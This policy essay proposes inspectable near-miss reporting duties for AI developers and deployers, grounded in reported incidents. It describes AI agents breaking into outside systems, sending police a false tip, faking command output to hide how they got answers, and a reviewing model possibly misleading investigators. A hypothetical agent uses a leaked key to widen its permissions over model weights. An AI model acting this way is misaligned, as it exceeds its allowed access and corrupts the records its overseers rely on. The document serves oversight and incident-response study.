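On 18 July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe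 a suspect.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The model had sent it 72 days earlier. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

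If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent time on a false lead or questioned an innocent person. That makes it a fair example of a near-miss, but it would have been a poor fit for either kind of duty. A 48-hour deadline counted from the event would have passed ten weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew about it, and a deadline counted from discovery would have put no pressure on the company to look sooner.

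The tip was already in the logs when Anthropic published the results on 9 September of its search of 481 million transcripts. The search may not have covered this test, or Anthropic may have considered the tip too minor to mention beside a break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other events that the company considers much less severe than the earlier incidents, including a model getting around a restriction to reach data that cost money. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

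### When someone else runs the test

All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that Irregular had built, so the evidence and the responsibility were split between two companies. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Neither knew the connection was open. Irregular helped with the first search and was also running its own investigation. OSHA's rule brings contractors into the investigation in such cases.

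The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported an incident that occurred while it was testing Claude Mythos 5. A duty that applied only to companies that train frontier models would not cover much of this testing, since a small testing firm can mistakenly connect a powerful model to the internet as easily as its developer can.

### What the outside reviewers could see

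OpenAI invited METR to examine the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting. Nearly all the transcripts the reviewers saw dated from 7 July or later, after the other two warnings. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards and its planned fixes, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of who knew what in May, June and early July therefore comes from OpenAI, and METR could not check it.

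More data changed the reviewers' conclusions. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Before the third, OpenAI provided 1,196 from a broader search. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" as a result. If the review had ended after the planned two days, METR would have published a less accurate account in good faith.

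The reviewers could not run the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the kind of experiment that led Anthropic to revise its explanation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. The reviewers found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

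Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had faked the output of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small tests, but the agents were working on ways to hide how they had obtained their answers. An inspector of AI transcripts therefore has to consider that the model under investigation may have altered the log, in addition to the careless entries a refinery inspector may have to allow for.

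METR praised OpenAI for supplying more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and letting staff speak openly during a hectic period. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and METR stated that nothing important had been removed except what the text pointed out. METR also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason for this concern, since access would not depend on an invitation.

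Jackson and Ford object that the company that built the model also chose the investigators and decided what they saw. That criticism is fair, even though OpenAI went further than the law clearly required. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR would also like investigators to be able to search training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. In OpenAI's case, such a search would have led back to May.

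## How would an inspectable near-miss duty work for AI developers and deployers?

METR could search a developer's training data for earlier incidents only if the developer had kept the data and had to hand it over. A near-miss duty therefore has to specify in advance which events a firm must notice, what it must keep and who may inspect it. The chemical and aviation rules, the US guidance of October 2026 and several published proposals provide models for most of these requirements.

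A hypothetical case helps to test them. Suppose a developer lets AI agents maintain the code that its researchers use. An agent needs to install a software package, but the system refuses permission. The agent searches old files, finds an access key that an engineer left in a script, and tries to use it to widen its own permissions on a server that stores the weights of an unreleased model. The attempt fails because the key expired four days earlier. Nobody had chosen the expiry date with agents in mind, so the developer was lucky.

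### Which events count

Under a trigger like OSHA's, the engineer on call would have to judge whether the attempt could reasonably have led to a catastrophe. Nobody knows what the agent would have done with wider permissions, and an engineer who isn't sure can close the alert. The US agencies' definition of a control near-miss is easier to apply, because the engineer only has to judge whether the agent came close to compromising its operator's controls. But the agent arguably broke the rules already by trying the key, which would make this a full control incident. If the law puts incidents and near-misses in the same log, staff don't have to decide which one it was before recording it.

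Wei and Heim describe several ways to define a reportable event, including lists of event types and thresholds based on outcomes, system behaviour or broken procedures. They consider it unclear which suits AI. For someone on call at night, a list of behaviours is probably the most usable. An event would go in the log if an agent, without its operator's instructions, did or tried to do any of these:

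- use credentials or permissions that nobody gave it
- reach a network or an outside system beyond its task
- copy model weights or start another copy of itself
- interfere with logging, monitoring or shutdown
- communicate with other agents through a channel its operator did not provide

A list will miss behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so the duty also needs a general clause covering, for example, any event that led staff to stop an agent. A general clause on its own would be easy to evade. Wei and Heim cite research on US carmakers, whose regulator had been unclear about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. The carmakers denied that the problems were safety-related, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

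The list would also cover many events. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios story that said OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by late September 2026. OSHA allows 100 hours for the paperwork on one incident at a large chemical site. At that rate, 20,000 episodes would take 2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people.

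The duty therefore needs to require more investigation for more serious events. The developer could log every event automatically, investigate similar minor events as a group, and reserve a full root cause analysis for the worst. One way to grade an event is by what stopped it. An event can go into a group if a control built for the purpose blocked the agent, but it gets the full analysis if the agent failed only by luck, as with the expired key. Grouping does create a risk that a serious event will go unnoticed among many minor ones that look like it.

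GovAI recommends that incident rules cover training, evaluation and internal use. A rule limited to public products would miss the invented case. Frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, according to *Scaling Securely* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. Training needs a narrower rule, though, because models misbehave constantly during it and developers use it to correct them. A sensible rule would exclude cheating inside the training or test environment but cover any case where a model breaks out of that environment or nearly does.

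### When the clock starts, and who investigates

Suppose the agent tried the key at 02:14 on 2 March 2027. The developer's monitor, which reads transcripts in batches, raised an alert at 09:30 on 4 March, and an engineer confirmed the event that afternoon. A 48-hour limit that ran from the event, like OSHA's, would have expired about seven hours before the alert. If the limit ran from confirmation instead, a firm could extend it by delaying confirmation.

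The alert is a better starting point because its timestamp needs no interpretation. However, a developer could gain time by making its monitor less sensitive or running it only once a month. The log should record all three times so that an inspector can judge the delay between the event and the alert separately.

The duty could require the developer to preserve the evidence as soon as an alert is raised, start investigating within 48 hours of the alert and write a first report within 30 days. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the root cause analysis is already complete. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports for the same reason. Anthropic's change of mind between July and September also supports phased reports, so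 the developer should have to add a dated revision whenever its explanation changes.

Firms would have to run most investigations themselves because there would be so many. The team should include someone who knows the agent's software, someone from security and someone who doesn't answer to the project's manager. If an outside company built the test, it should take part too. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. These would be more credible but slower, and few people are qualified to run them. Critics already complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research instead of hiring established incident response firms, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Those firms know how break-ins work but have less experience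 of finding out why a model attempted one.

Someone must also decide whether the agents can keep running. CyberScoop reports that the federal guidance calls for executives who know the risks to be personally involved in pausing or restarting a project. The log entry should give the executive's job title and list the findings that person had read. This requirement would have given OpenAI's leaders a reason in July 2026 to ask what their staff already knew about the message board.

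### What to keep, and for how long

The developer needs more than the transcript, because agents had faked the output of their own commands in some of the transcripts METR read. It also needs server and network logs that the agent cannot write to, the agent's instructions and permissions, the monitor's output, and staff messages about the event. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes that every action an AI system takes should leave a record of the evidence it used, its uncertainty at the time, and the policy rule that authorised it. For the attempt with the old key, the entry for the policy rule would be blank, and software could easily search for blank entries.

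GovAI adds that developers need more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent. If every run has its own number and that number appears in the network logs, a developer can tell a victim within minutes whether one of its agents was responsible. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect the attack to its own agents.

The developer must also keep the model, which it might otherwise replace within months. Investigators need to re-run it to test their explanations, as Anthropic did, so a runnable copy of the model and its software should stay available until the investigation closes. But a stored copy of a dangerous model is worth stealing, so the developer would have to encrypt it and require two people to unlock it.

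Retention periods can differ by type of record. Anthropic didn't discover its January incident until August, so the EU's usual six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems would be too short for raw transcripts of tests and internal use. A year would have been enough in that case. Customers' conversations may need a shorter limit because they contain personal data. Developers could keep the evidence attached to a log entry for five years, and the entry itself for as long as they use that model or its successors, much like the Part 5 rule for airlines' risk assessments.

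The developer could send the regulator a daily cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The regulator would learn nothing about the log's contents, but an inspector could later check whether the log still matches that day's version. This check would not detect events that the developer never logged.

### From the alert to a closed action

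In the invented case, the engineer suspends every agent with access to the server and opens an entry. Investigators then restart the agent 200 times from the moment the system refused permission. In 38 runs, it searches for a key. They also review the previous 90 days and find 11 earlier attempts, nine of which the monitor had missed.

The developer first tries to fix the problem by letting agents ask a person for access. In a new test, agents still look for keys in 9 of 200 runs, so the problem stays open. In May the developer retrains the model on examples in which an agent asks and waits, and agents don't look for keys in any of the next 200 runs.

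Even with none in 200 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. If agents meet such a refusal 10,000 times a month, they might still look for a key as many as 150 times. Removing the keys from old files therefore matters at least as much as the retraining.

| Field | Log entry NM-2027-014 |
|---|---|
| Times | Event 2 March 2027, 02:14; alert 4 March, 09:30; confirmation 4 March, 16:10; investigation began 5 March, 10:00 |
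| Setting | Internal use of an unreleased model to maintain research code |
| What happened | The agent lacked permission to install a package, found an engineer's key in an old script and tried to use it to widen its own permissions |
| What stopped it | The key had expired on 26 February; no control meant for agents blocked the attempt |
| Worst credible outcome | The agent copies or alters the weights of an unreleased model |
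| Grade | Highest, with full root cause analysis |
| Evidence | Transcript, server and network logs, permissions, monitor output, staff messages, runnable copy of the model |
| Related events | 11 earlier attempts since 2 December 2026; the monitor missed nine |
| Established causes | Keys in shared files; no approved way for an agent to request access; monitoring in batches |
| Suspected cause | Training rewarded finished tasks and gave no credit for stopping to ask |
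| Action 1 | Remove keys from shared files and scan daily. Owner: head of infrastructure security. Due 19 March. A full scan on 18 March found none |
| Action 2 | Let agents request access from a person. Owner: head of agent software. Due 31 March. In place 29 March, but failed its test on 2 April (9 of 200 runs) |
| Action 3 | Monitor agents live on servers that hold weights. Owner: head of monitoring. Due 30 April. Caught 48 of 50 planted attempts on 27 April |
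| Action 4 | Retrain the model to ask and wait. Owner: head of training. Due 31 May. Passed its test on 24 May (0 of 200 runs) |
| Restart | The chief security officer read the findings and let agents back on the server on 28 April, without access to the weights |
| Warning to others | On 6 April the developer warned customers that its released model had the same habit in 21 of 200 runs |
| Closure | 1 June, by a reviewer from outside the four teams |

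The entry gives job titles for the people who must act but does not name the engineer who left the key in the script. That engineer may be the best witness, and the next one to find an old key will be watching how the first is treated. Each action has a test it can fail, so an inspector reading this entry could see at once that Action 2 had not worked.

### How to inspect millions of transcripts

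METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read, CyberScoop reports. The federal guidance cautions against relying on AI alone. An inspector would also have too much to read. An inspector who picked transcripts at random would need to read about 3.9 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one event as rare as Anthropic's break-ins.

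An inspector would do much better to start with alerts that the firm reviewed and dismissed. If a share f of them should have been logged, a random sample of n has a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance of finding one, the inspector needs to check 29 alerts if the firm wrongly dismissed one in ten, or 299 if it wrongly dismissed one in a hundred. At an hour each, 299 alerts would take less than eight weeks. Sampling dismissed alerts raises p, the chance of catching an omission, far above OSHA's record.

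Sampling alerts will not uncover events that the monitor missed. To estimate how often it misses misbehaviour, the inspector could plant 50 transcripts of known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. This test would also expose a developer that had made its monitor less sensitive to avoid triggering the deadline. It covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the inspector thought of, so people should still read a small random sample of all transcripts.

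Few regulators have staff who could do this. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and that state legislatures largely lack technical advisers. But there are few firms to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and argues that, at this scale, a government could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Thirty inspectors, six for each lab, would cost $9 million a year at $300,000 each, although developers could easily offer the best of them more.

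In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favor private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise and agility. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and how it makes safety decisions. Serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and findings would lapse once their assumptions no longer held, which suits models that change every few months. To protect auditors' independence, the paper proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Congress is considering a similar approach in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that combines independent audits with incident reporting.

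Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's own statements. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, and only the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company. Even an inspector with full legal powers would face the same technical limits, so a clean inspection would not prove that the log is complete.

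Inspectors will also see trade secrets and methods of attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects the firm, but FAA inspectors at United could not do their work properly when they had to leave the evidence behind. As a compromise, inspectors could copy whatever supports a finding to a secure government system, exempt from public records requests, and leave the rest with the developer.

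### What a deployer can see

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Someone emails the agent to say that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the account number. A clerk stops a payment of $240,000 because the new account is in a stranger's name. The bank can see the email, the change and the payment, but it can't see how the model weighed the email against its instructions. The developer may have that information but not know that anything went wrong.

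Under the federal guidance, this case is not a control near-miss, because an attacker instructed the agent. A deployer therefore needs a trigger based on harm, and it is better placed than a developer to apply one. A bank knows what a misdirected payment costs, and a hospital pharmacist knows what could happen if an AI-written discharge note leaves out a blood thinner.

California's and New York's laws place duties only on model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work. A workable division would base each party's duties on what it can observe.

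| | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the system | Product, version, settings and permissions | Exact model version, training history and a runnable copy |
| Records of the event | Input, output, actions taken, and who noticed | The model's reasoning, results of safety filters and the request log |
| Judgement to make | What could have happened to the patient or customer | Whether the cause lies in the model and affects other customers |
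| What to pass on | Request number, time and a short description, without names | The cause, the remedy and a warning to other deployers |

The deployer could have five days to tell the developer about a near-miss, and the developer would then have to preserve its matching logs and reply. A request number lets the developer find the right record without receiving a patient's file. If the developer's contract requires it to delete customers' data at once, the deployer has to keep the input and output itself.

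Passing events up the chain also suits how people report problems. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A bank that builds its agent from several companies' models may not know which of them to tell, so it should first contact the company that sold it the agent.

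Organisations have to do some preparation before anything fails. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, advises them to list their agents' accounts and keys, map where data flows, document how their systems fail and decide what they can isolate. Hugging Face would have needed a plan for a break-in caused by a supplier's own internal test. SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a checklist whether a company's plan covers this, including whom to call and what to request.

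The duty would burden a small dental practice that uses AI to write letters, so it should probably apply only to uses where a mistake could kill, injure or cause large financial losses. Even there, staff will never log many near-misses. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the most consequential failures often look plausible and that organisations come to treat them as normal. A pharmacist who corrects three discharge notes a day may stop thinking of the errors as events to log. The hospital could have its software count the corrections, then investigate a sample itself.

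Testing firms may be neither developers nor deployers in the usual sense. In October 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, and the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts that the agents returned to the live site twice after Trajectory redirected them to a copy. Trajectory and Epoch both published reports voluntarily. To cover such cases, the duty should fall on whoever runs the agent, and the model's developer should be obliged to help.

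### When no developer is watching

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer sees no transcripts, alerts or victims. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang, who describe the demonstration, conclude that incident reporting has to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open model is poorly placed to observe incidents.

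A hospital or bank that runs an open model holds all the logs, so it takes on the developer's record-keeping as well as its own. It can investigate what the agent did but may lack the skill to find out why. The original developer should still have to keep its training records, accept reports from users and publish warnings. It can correct the next version but cannot recall the copies already in use.

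Companies that rent out computers or host models could keep records of which models run on their machines and investigate complaints from victims. This would help trace attacks, but reading customers' transcripts would raise serious privacy problems. No near-miss duty can cover criminals who run modified models at home, because they will not keep logs for inspectors. Police and network defenders would have to deal with them.

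### Should near-misses go to the government?

Several proposals would have firms share some of these records with outsiders, and they disagree mainly about whether sharing should be compulsory. GovAI wants compulsory reporting to include near-misses. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, thinks voluntary sharing is generally better for near-misses. It argues that broad reporting triggers would bury the important reports, that firms would interpret vague triggers differently, and that firms would share less with each other if sharing could trigger a duty to report.

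The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty. But Pennsylvania's experience supports their worry about volume, and researchers with no such interest take a similar view. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with compulsory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and making reports of lesser harms voluntary, to build trust and keep costs down. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would also make near-miss reports voluntary.

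Voluntary sharing has been partly tested. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including model autonomy. The Forum says the agreement led to concrete safety improvements in its first year, although the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how members used it unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, yet Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July 2026.

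An internal log avoids much of this dispute because it cannot flood a regulator with reports. GovAI's recommendations on preserving data, planning corrections and checking that firms make them would work just as well for records that stay with the firm. Its proposal to pilot safe harbours would also suit internal records, since lawyers can use them against the firm. A pilot could protect log entries about internal use for two years, while inspectors plant events to see whether firms log more of them. With about five developers, the result would be suggestive at best.

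### Three ways to combine the log with outside reports

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. All three hybrids here keep the internal log and the inspector and cover the same types of incident, but they differ on the other six dimensions.

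| | Reports above a severity line | Periodic summaries | Confidential third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Quick response and accountability | Oversight of trends | Learning across firms |
| Sender and recipient | Developer to regulator | Developer to regulator | Developer or employee to a body that cannot punish |
| Closeness to harm | Harm and the gravest near-misses | All logged events, as totals and examples | Mainly near-misses |
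| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes | Usually voluntary |
| Who knows the firm's name | Regulator | Regulator | Only the third party |
| What happens next | Inspection, orders or warnings | Targeted inspection | Anonymous alerts and studies |

The developer sends the regulator only the most serious entries, those above a severity line, so a small staff could study each one. The attempt with the expired key would qualify, because only luck stopped it. Compulsory reports may also make firms more careful. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

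The firm grades its own events and benefits from grading them low. OpenAI's staff could have put the May sighting below the threshold in good faith. A threshold based on facts, such as whether an agent reached the internet, leaves less room for judgement than one based on predicted harm. Inspectors could also read the entries just below the threshold and check whether there are suspiciously many. Neither measure helps when an event's seriousness becomes clear only after several more like it.

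Each quarter, the developer could send the regulator a summary giving the number of agent runs, alerts and log entries, the median delay between event and alert, and the number of overdue corrections. The regulator could then visit, for example, a developer whose log entries had fallen while its agent runs had doubled. California and New York already require something close to this for developers' internal use of their models, and IAPS has proposed a single reporting standard for both states and the EU.

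Summaries are slow, however. If each is due 30 days after the quarter ends, the regulator learns of an event about 75 days after it happens, on average. The summary covering OpenAI's sighting of 26 May would have been due on 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Totals also omit the details that connect one event to another. Summaries are therefore more useful for identifying a badly run safety programme than for warning of a particular attack.

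**A confidential third party** could collect near-miss reports, as NASA does for aviation. NASA's system has received over 2 million reports. An AI equivalent could take reports from firms and individual engineers, remove their names and alert every developer to a shared problem, such as agents that build message boards.

Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a reporting system modelled on NASA's. Wei and Heim doubt that NASA's approach would transfer easily to AI, where competition discourages sharing and there are almost no unions to help run a programme like aviation's ASAP. The small number of firms may be an even bigger obstacle. With five developers, any one that reads another's anonymous report has a one in four chance of guessing the source without using any details. Removing enough detail to hide the source could leave nothing an engineer can use, which has already been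 a problem with offshore oil companies' near-miss data.

Congress could require developers to send their reports to the third party and bar the use of those reports in court. It gave similar protection to the analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, but left that sharing voluntary. Under a requirement, every developer would know that its rivals were contributing too. The law would still need an exception letting the third party warn victims, such as an outside company whose systems an agent had entered, even if the warning identified the developer.
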